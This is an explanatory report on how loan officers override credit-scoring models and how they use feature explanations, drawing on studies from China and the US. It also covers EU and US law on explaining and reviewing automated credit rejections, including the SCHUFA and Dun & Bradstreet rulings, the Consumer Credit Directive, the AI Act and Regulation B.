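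On 1 July 2024, the company began weighting the default rate of an officer's recent loans equally with the number of approvals. After that, soft information mattered more and hometown ties mattered less, but falling behind colleagues and working at busy hours did more harm. The policy may have caused these changes, but it applied to everyone at once, so another difference between the two halves of the year could also have caused them.

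Chen and colleagues read two of the circumstances as signs of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it performs better. One is that the borrower has loans from other lenders, a complicated case that models should handle well. The December draft treated the same variable as a sign of complexity, and the data don't show which reading is right.

The other circumstance is that the officer asks for documents the model has already processed. An officer who suspects a wrong entry has to ask for the original, so this result doesn't show that such requests are a waste of time. The effect also falls to −0.20 and is no longer significant when the analysis includes all twelve circumstances. Officers made these requests less often when they had soft information to write about, so a request may partly indicate that the officer had learned nothing new.

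The evidence that soft information helps is also less robust than the evidence that personal ties hurt. In another check, Chen and colleagues assumed that the client would have borrowed the same amount on the model's terms unless that amount exceeded the model's limit. Under this assumption, long comments, business prospects and family support no longer had significant effects, but the effect of a shared home province was still −0.89. Together, all twelve circumstances, the month, the industry and the individual officer explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contributions.

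Liu expects the estimates for soft information to be too favourable as well, because the data leave out rejected applicants, and officers often turn an applicant down when they hear that the family won't help. The estimates for personal ties may be too mild, because the missing rejections probably come from the stricter officers.

### Loans the model had rejected

The December draft gives separate results for loans that officers approved against the model's recommendation and loans that officers and the model both approved. It uses the older, higher interest rate for the hypothetical loans, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table above.

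| Circumstance | Model had rejected | Model had approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | +0.66 | +0.47 |
| Support from the borrower's family | +1.07 | +0.61 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit | +1.07 | (+0.16) |
| Referral | +0.24 | (+0.16) |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.62 | (−0.49) |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.60 | −1.08 |
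| Industry unfamiliar to the officer | −0.84 | (−0.35) |

The lawsuit explanations are the most relevant of these to feature attributions. A lawsuit in the file normally counts against a borrower, but one officer noted that the client was the plaintiff, and another that the client had proved all the cases were closed. Both entries were correct, and the officers found out what they meant. An attribution that ranks "lawsuit" first could prompt an officer to ask about it, just as a late payment might lead an officer to discover a hospital stay. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether anything in the model's report had prompted these officers' questions.

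Loan officers can discover that a client is the plaintiff in a lawsuit, but they can also be too lenient with someone from their home area. Both effects were larger when the model had recommended rejection, presumably because officers then had more room to change the result, for better or worse.

In the April analysis, the officers' contribution was 1.75 percentage points higher on loans the model had rejected than on other loans. This difference isn't strong evidence for overriding rejections, because it disappears once the analysis accounts for the amount, interest rate and term. The calculation treats a rejection as a loan on the model's terms, so it mostly credits officers for lending more and can't measure the gain from approving loans the model rejected.

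### A slider for trade creditors

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment instead of using a hypothetical loan. They worked with Credit2B, a US platform that scores business customers for suppliers who sell goods on credit. Its model scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers received a slider that let them move the recommended line up or down, with instructions to use it if they had private information about a customer.

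Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than the others. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, moving credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group, and their sales orders grew by 68% more.

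The improvement in payments came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. For other private firms and for public companies, suppliers did no better with the slider than without it. Costello and colleagues conclude that staff add most when a model has little data on a customer. Payments got worse where many suppliers competed for the same customer, though the suppliers may have accepted this in exchange for more sales. According to the abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the slider's effects were more generally stronger in competitive markets.

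This is better evidence that discretion can improve lending than the Chinese records are, because discretion was assigned at random. It is less direct evidence about rejections, because the suppliers mostly adjusted credit for existing customers. Two months is also too short to see many serious defaults.

### Officers without the model's advice

Two other studies compared officers with a machine instead of letting officers revise its recommendations. Jansen and colleagues used 140,000 car-loan applications that a large US lender had randomly assigned to human underwriters or a machine. As reported earlier, the machine produced higher profits and lower default rates. The human process did much worse on risky and complex loans, while the machine's results stayed fairly steady. The gap was also larger where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, for example where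 underwriters could gain by underpricing a loan to win the business.

Liu, who wrote the discussion of the Chinese paper, also wrote the study mentioned earlier, in which a model used recorded data much better than loan officers at a small-business lender in China did. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts, combined them in simpler ways and gave too much weight to striking ones.

These results are compatible with those of Costello and colleagues, because an officer can be worse than a model at weighing a long file and still know something that isn't in it. The comparisons suggest that officers should let the model weigh the recorded facts and override it mainly when they have information that the file lacks. The large losses on borrowers with several loans at the Chinese company also support this.

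None of these studies isolates the effect of feature explanations. Costello and colleagues varied how much freedom lenders had. Liu, like Jansen and colleagues, compared decisions that humans and machines made separately. At the Chinese company, nobody compared officers who saw the model's reasons with officers who saw only its recommendation. Only the field experiments with loan evaluators, described earlier, varied the explanation itself.

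### What staff say about their overrides

Before they introduced the slider, Costello and colleagues surveyed the platform's users. Only 14% replied. They rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average, but 17% of them gave a rating below 5, saying that the scores were too strict or too lenient. One respondent praised the scores for well-established companies but said that they fell short for certain clients with whom the respondent had built a rapport.

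Staff also kept notes on some customers, and were more likely to have notes on those whose credit they later moved far from the recommendation. In one note, a customer promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". No feature in a credit file would record such a promise, though a customer who can't pay might make the same one.

Comments from officers at the Chinese company are similar. One attributed a rise in a borrower's debts to a house renovation that had since finished. Another mentioned two daughters with little debt who were willing to support the business. Chen and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion by quoting the view that more than ten years of experience gives officers better judgement than the model.

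Lenders shouldn't take such accounts at face value. The Chinese officers wrote their comments to justify a decision to their employer, and an officer who approves a loan as a favour also has to write a justification. The comments still deserve some weight, because loans with certain kinds of stated reasons turned out better than others.

### Who may override, and how lenders can keep track

Lenders differ widely in how much they let staff depart from a score. Costello and colleagues report that some suppliers on the platform had to follow the recommended line strictly, some could depart from it within limits, and others could do so with approval from senior management. Most of the suppliers they spoke to also required the credit report to approve a loan. The slider was useful partly because it changed the figure on that report, so staff could use their own judgement and still comply with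 the procedure.

An algorithm's effect also depends on whether it gives the officer a decision or only a score. Yanting Chen and co-authors studied a lender that first gave officers a score as advice and later let an algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it (*Journal of Banking and Finance*). After the algorithm began deciding, officers made only modest adjustments. The gap between local and nonlocal borrowers in how much they could borrow against their collateral shrank substantially, with no increase in the difference between their default rates. The advisory score alone had made no noticeable difference.

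The later rule therefore reduced a bias that information had not reduced. But an officer who must actively change a decision may also hesitate when a change is justified, and modest adjustments could mean that officers missed good applicants. Lenders may also want to keep overrides for other reasons. Khoei (2026) suggests that people could protect a lender when an unexpected shock, such as COVID-19, makes the model's training data a poor guide.

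A lender that monitors overrides should count both approvals of applicants the model would reject and rejections of applicants it would approve. If officers make many of these rejections, they may create more wrongful rejections than they prevent. Liu asks Chen and colleagues to report how often officers reject applicants the model would approve, by month, officer, industry and level of risk. He would worry little about a rate below 5%, but would want stronger warnings about the results if it were 20% to 30%.

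As in the earlier comparison of four officers, a lender can't tell from the override rate alone whether officers choose the right applicants. The lender would learn more by recording the reason for each override next to the model's estimate of default risk, then comparing that estimate with how many borrowers default. Suppose a lender approves 200 rejected applicants because of family support and another 200 because of a referral, and the model estimated a 30% risk of default for both groups. If 36 borrowers (18%) in the first group default and 59 (29.5%) in the second, family support seems to be useful information that the model lacks, while a referral adds almost nothing. The lender could run the same comparison for overrides that began with a question about a feature at the top of the explanation's list.

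## Legal cases and rules on explaining and reviewing rejections

Lenders largely decide how far officers may depart from a model, but the law limits how lenders can treat rejected applicants. In the United States, these applicants have a right to specific reasons. In the EU, they can often also demand that a person review the decision, and that person may be a loan officer who sees a list of features.

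Courts and data-protection authorities have examined a few rejections closely enough to show what companies told applicants and what they withheld, but did not try to find out whether the applicants would have repaid. The cases also began with people persistent enough to complain, so they can't show how often lenders reject good applicants.

### SCHUFA: a score that nobody had to explain

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells credit scores to banks and other firms. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors in the calculation and their weights as trade secrets, and said that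 its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects someone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

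The German court that heard the woman's case saw a gap in these rules. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give her an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give her one because it had only the score. The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons).

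Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported that the GDPR prohibits lenders from giving Schufa's scores a determining role. That summary leaves out the GDPR's exceptions. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provides an exception.

The ruling affects lenders whose officers rarely depart from a score bought from another company, because the score still counts as the decision even if a person signs off on it. The CJEU didn't rule on scores from a lender's own model. Its reasoning probably applies to those scores too if officers almost always accept the model's recommendation, but a court would have to confirm that.

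A list of features could have shown this applicant which entry lowered her score most, but not whether that entry was false. To dispute an entry, she also needed its details, such as the creditor, the date and the amount. An officer at the lender was in a worse position, with a score from outside and nothing to check it against. She complained to the data-protection authority in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, by which time an explanation was of little use for that loan.

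### Dun & Bradstreet: explaining so that someone can object

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low. Bauer and colleagues recount that she later obtained a score showing very good credit standing, but couldn't get a clear explanation of how the original score was produced.

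An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving a customer meaningful information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing this finding then asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

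The CJEU says the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision, which gives a practical test of whether a list is good enough. The earlier applicant had a 35% probability of default, and the list showed +0.9 for a late payment and +0.7 for card utilisation. The lender could add that it would have approved the application without the late payment, or with utilisation at 35%. If the late payment belongs to someone else, the applicant then knows that the error caused the rejection. If it's genuine, the applicant learns how to qualify next time but has no new ground for an objection.

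The words "actually applied" also matter in this case. Even a correct list for the very good score the customer got later would have explained a calculation that had nothing to do with the refusal. She needed the data and the result from the day the operator turned her down, and an officer reviewing the refusal would have needed the same. A lender that recalculates the score for the review, with newer data or a newer model, has to keep the original score too.

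Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. Bauer and colleagues think disclosure could in principle extend even to a model's learned parameters, if these help someone understand or contest the result. The parameters of a logistic model with four features might help, but those of a model with hundreds of trees would be the kind of answer the CJEU rejected.

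### Two fines over rejected card applications

Two German authorities have punished companies for failing to explain automated rejections of people who appeared to have good credit. In May 2023, the Berlin data-protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000. The bank's algorithm had rejected a customer's online credit card application, although he had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank gave him general information about its scoring and refused to say why it considered him a poor risk.

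The commissioner's reasoning was similar to that of the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The customer couldn't meaningfully contest the decision without reasons specific to his case. The bank should have told him what data it had used, which factors had counted and what criteria had led to the rejection. A list of features with their recorded values would have given him most of this information and been far more useful than what he received.

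In September 2025, the Hamburg data-protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case. The company had used automated decisions to reject several customers' card applications despite their good credit standing, and it didn't properly answer the customers when they asked for the reasons.

Both authorities fined the companies for what they failed to tell people, and neither had to decide who would have repaid. The rejections were not necessarily wrongful, since good credit standing only makes repayment more likely.

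### A right to review when a person was already involved

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, is more directly relevant to loan officers. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender used automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the consumer that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

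Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the directive applies whenever the assessment involves such processing. A consumer can therefore ask for a review even if an officer looked at the score before the lender rejected the application. The directive's preamble says the explanation should include the "main variables", which a list of features would supply.

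The directive doesn't entitle anyone to a loan, and Article 18(8) doesn't specify what the reviewer must examine. A reviewer who sees only the record, the score and the list has no reason to decide differently. But applicants have a right to state their point of view, and they can use it to present facts that weren't in the model's input, such as the signed job contracts in the earlier example.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

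The EU's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on that output, and disregard or reverse it. Unlike the rights to an explanation, this rule addresses the needs of the model's user. It mentions interpretation tools, which include feature attributions, but a loan officer can't learn a model's limits from the attributions for one applicant.

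Article 86 gives applicants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so for many loans the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will matter more. Bauer and colleagues likewise read it as a fallback safeguard for decisions that might otherwise escape scrutiny.

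The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposed delay didn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so lenders need to check the current date for each article.

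### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected applicants in the United States to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't say only that an applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant moved in only last month.

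The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short of the average for all applicants, or of the average for applicants who only just passed. These are two references in the sense used for SHAP, and they can lead to different letters. Suppose the people who only just pass at the earlier lender average 0.8 late payments, 45% card utilisation, five years of credit history and an income of 45,000. The model puts such a record at 18%, just below the 20% cutoff. For the applicant at 35%, the contributions in log-odds are then:

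| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Card utilisation | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Length of credit history | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Annual income | −0.3 | −0.05 |

The first letter would begin with late payments and the second with card utilisation. Both would be lawful, and neither would mention that income counted in the applicant's favour. An officer who reviewed the rejection using only the letter would miss that, and might check the less important entry first.

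The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. In 2023, it said that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check that either circular still stands before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also argues that the law already requires specific and accurate reasons and that regulators should enforce it.

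Regulation B doesn't give applicants a right to have a person review a rejection. They can dispute errors with the credit bureau under a different law, but an applicant with a good explanation for an accurate but unfavorable record depends on the lender's willingness to listen.

### What the bank examiners look for

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. Following a presidential order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests closer human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences. Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no enforceable requirements,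 but banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

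The criticism is partly fair. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework acknowledges that AI can make outcomes harder to explain and that a bank's legal duties stay the same. But it leaves banks to work out what a good explanation is. A footnote says the framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, which are systems that can act on their own. Ordinary credit models built from decision trees come under separate model-risk guidance that US bank regulators issued earlier in 2026. Alongside that guidance, the OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models.

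Better Markets' remedies would help good applicants less than the group's wording suggests, because a lender could give every rejected applicant a clear, accurate reason and still turn away many who would repay. Selective labels would hamper the auditors too, since repayment is observed only for applicants who were approved.

### Explanation and justification

Górski argued in 2026 that a credit decision needs a justification as well as an explanation. The "+0.9" for the late payment explains how it affected the score. To justify the rejection, the lender would have to show that the entry is correct, that late payments predict default among otherwise similar people, and that it may legally use them. It would also need a good reason for setting the cutoff at 20%.

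The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment sets out German rules of this second kind. A lender may use a score only if the data behind it can be shown, by a recognised statistical method, to be relevant to the prediction, and include more than the person's address. An unpaid debt that no court has confirmed and the debtor hasn't acknowledged can count if, among other conditions, the debtor received at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks before, and didn't dispute the claim. The German court seriously doubted that these rules were compatible with the GDPR, but they show what a justification might involve. An officer could check whether the reminders were sent, but not from the list of features, which would be the same either way. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the justification fails, as in the flawed-logic cases of the FCA's experiment.

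There is still a good case for feature-level reasons as a minimum. A lender can produce them automatically for every rejection, even for a €10 phone contract, where a full written justification might cost more than the contract earns. They also give the applicant something definite to dispute, such as a wrong entry. The Berlin customer would have been much better off with four specific reasons than with a general description of scoring.

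That minimum needs some protection because lenders can choose among explanations. In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) warn that a lender could choose one that shifts responsibility onto borrowers or hides discrimination. They propose accredited intermediaries that would produce standard reports and disclose the choice of method. This would make reasons more consistent between lenders, but an intermediary that studies only the model can't confirm that a recorded late payment was the applicant's.

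### The applicant's letter and the officer's file

Bauer and colleagues also argue that one explanation can't serve everybody. They want one report for consumers, with feature contributions and realistic ways to get a different result, and another for supervisors, with the model's overall behaviour. An officer reviewing a rejection needs something else again. For the applicant at 35%, the letter and the review file might look like this:

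| Subject | Letter to the applicant | File for the reviewing officer |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | One late payment on record, and which bureau reported it | The original entry, and what the applicant says happened |
| Card utilisation | 75% of the limit in use; the lender would have approved at 35% | Current balance and limit, and the model's result with any corrections |
| The estimate | The main reasons for rejection | 35% against a cutoff of 20%, and how accurate such estimates have been |
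| Other facts | How to submit them and ask for a review | Whether the model already uses them, and how earlier borrowers with similar facts repaid |

Most of the information in the officer's column can't come from an attribution. A lender that gives its officers only a copy of the applicant's letter may comply with the duty to give reasons, but the officers will have little information to use when the applicant objects. Bauer and colleagues want lenders to use explanations in handling complaints and managing overrides. An explanation could at least help the officer decide which entry to look up first. The officer also needs the authority to change the result, because otherwise the applicant can discuss the decision but the review can't change it.
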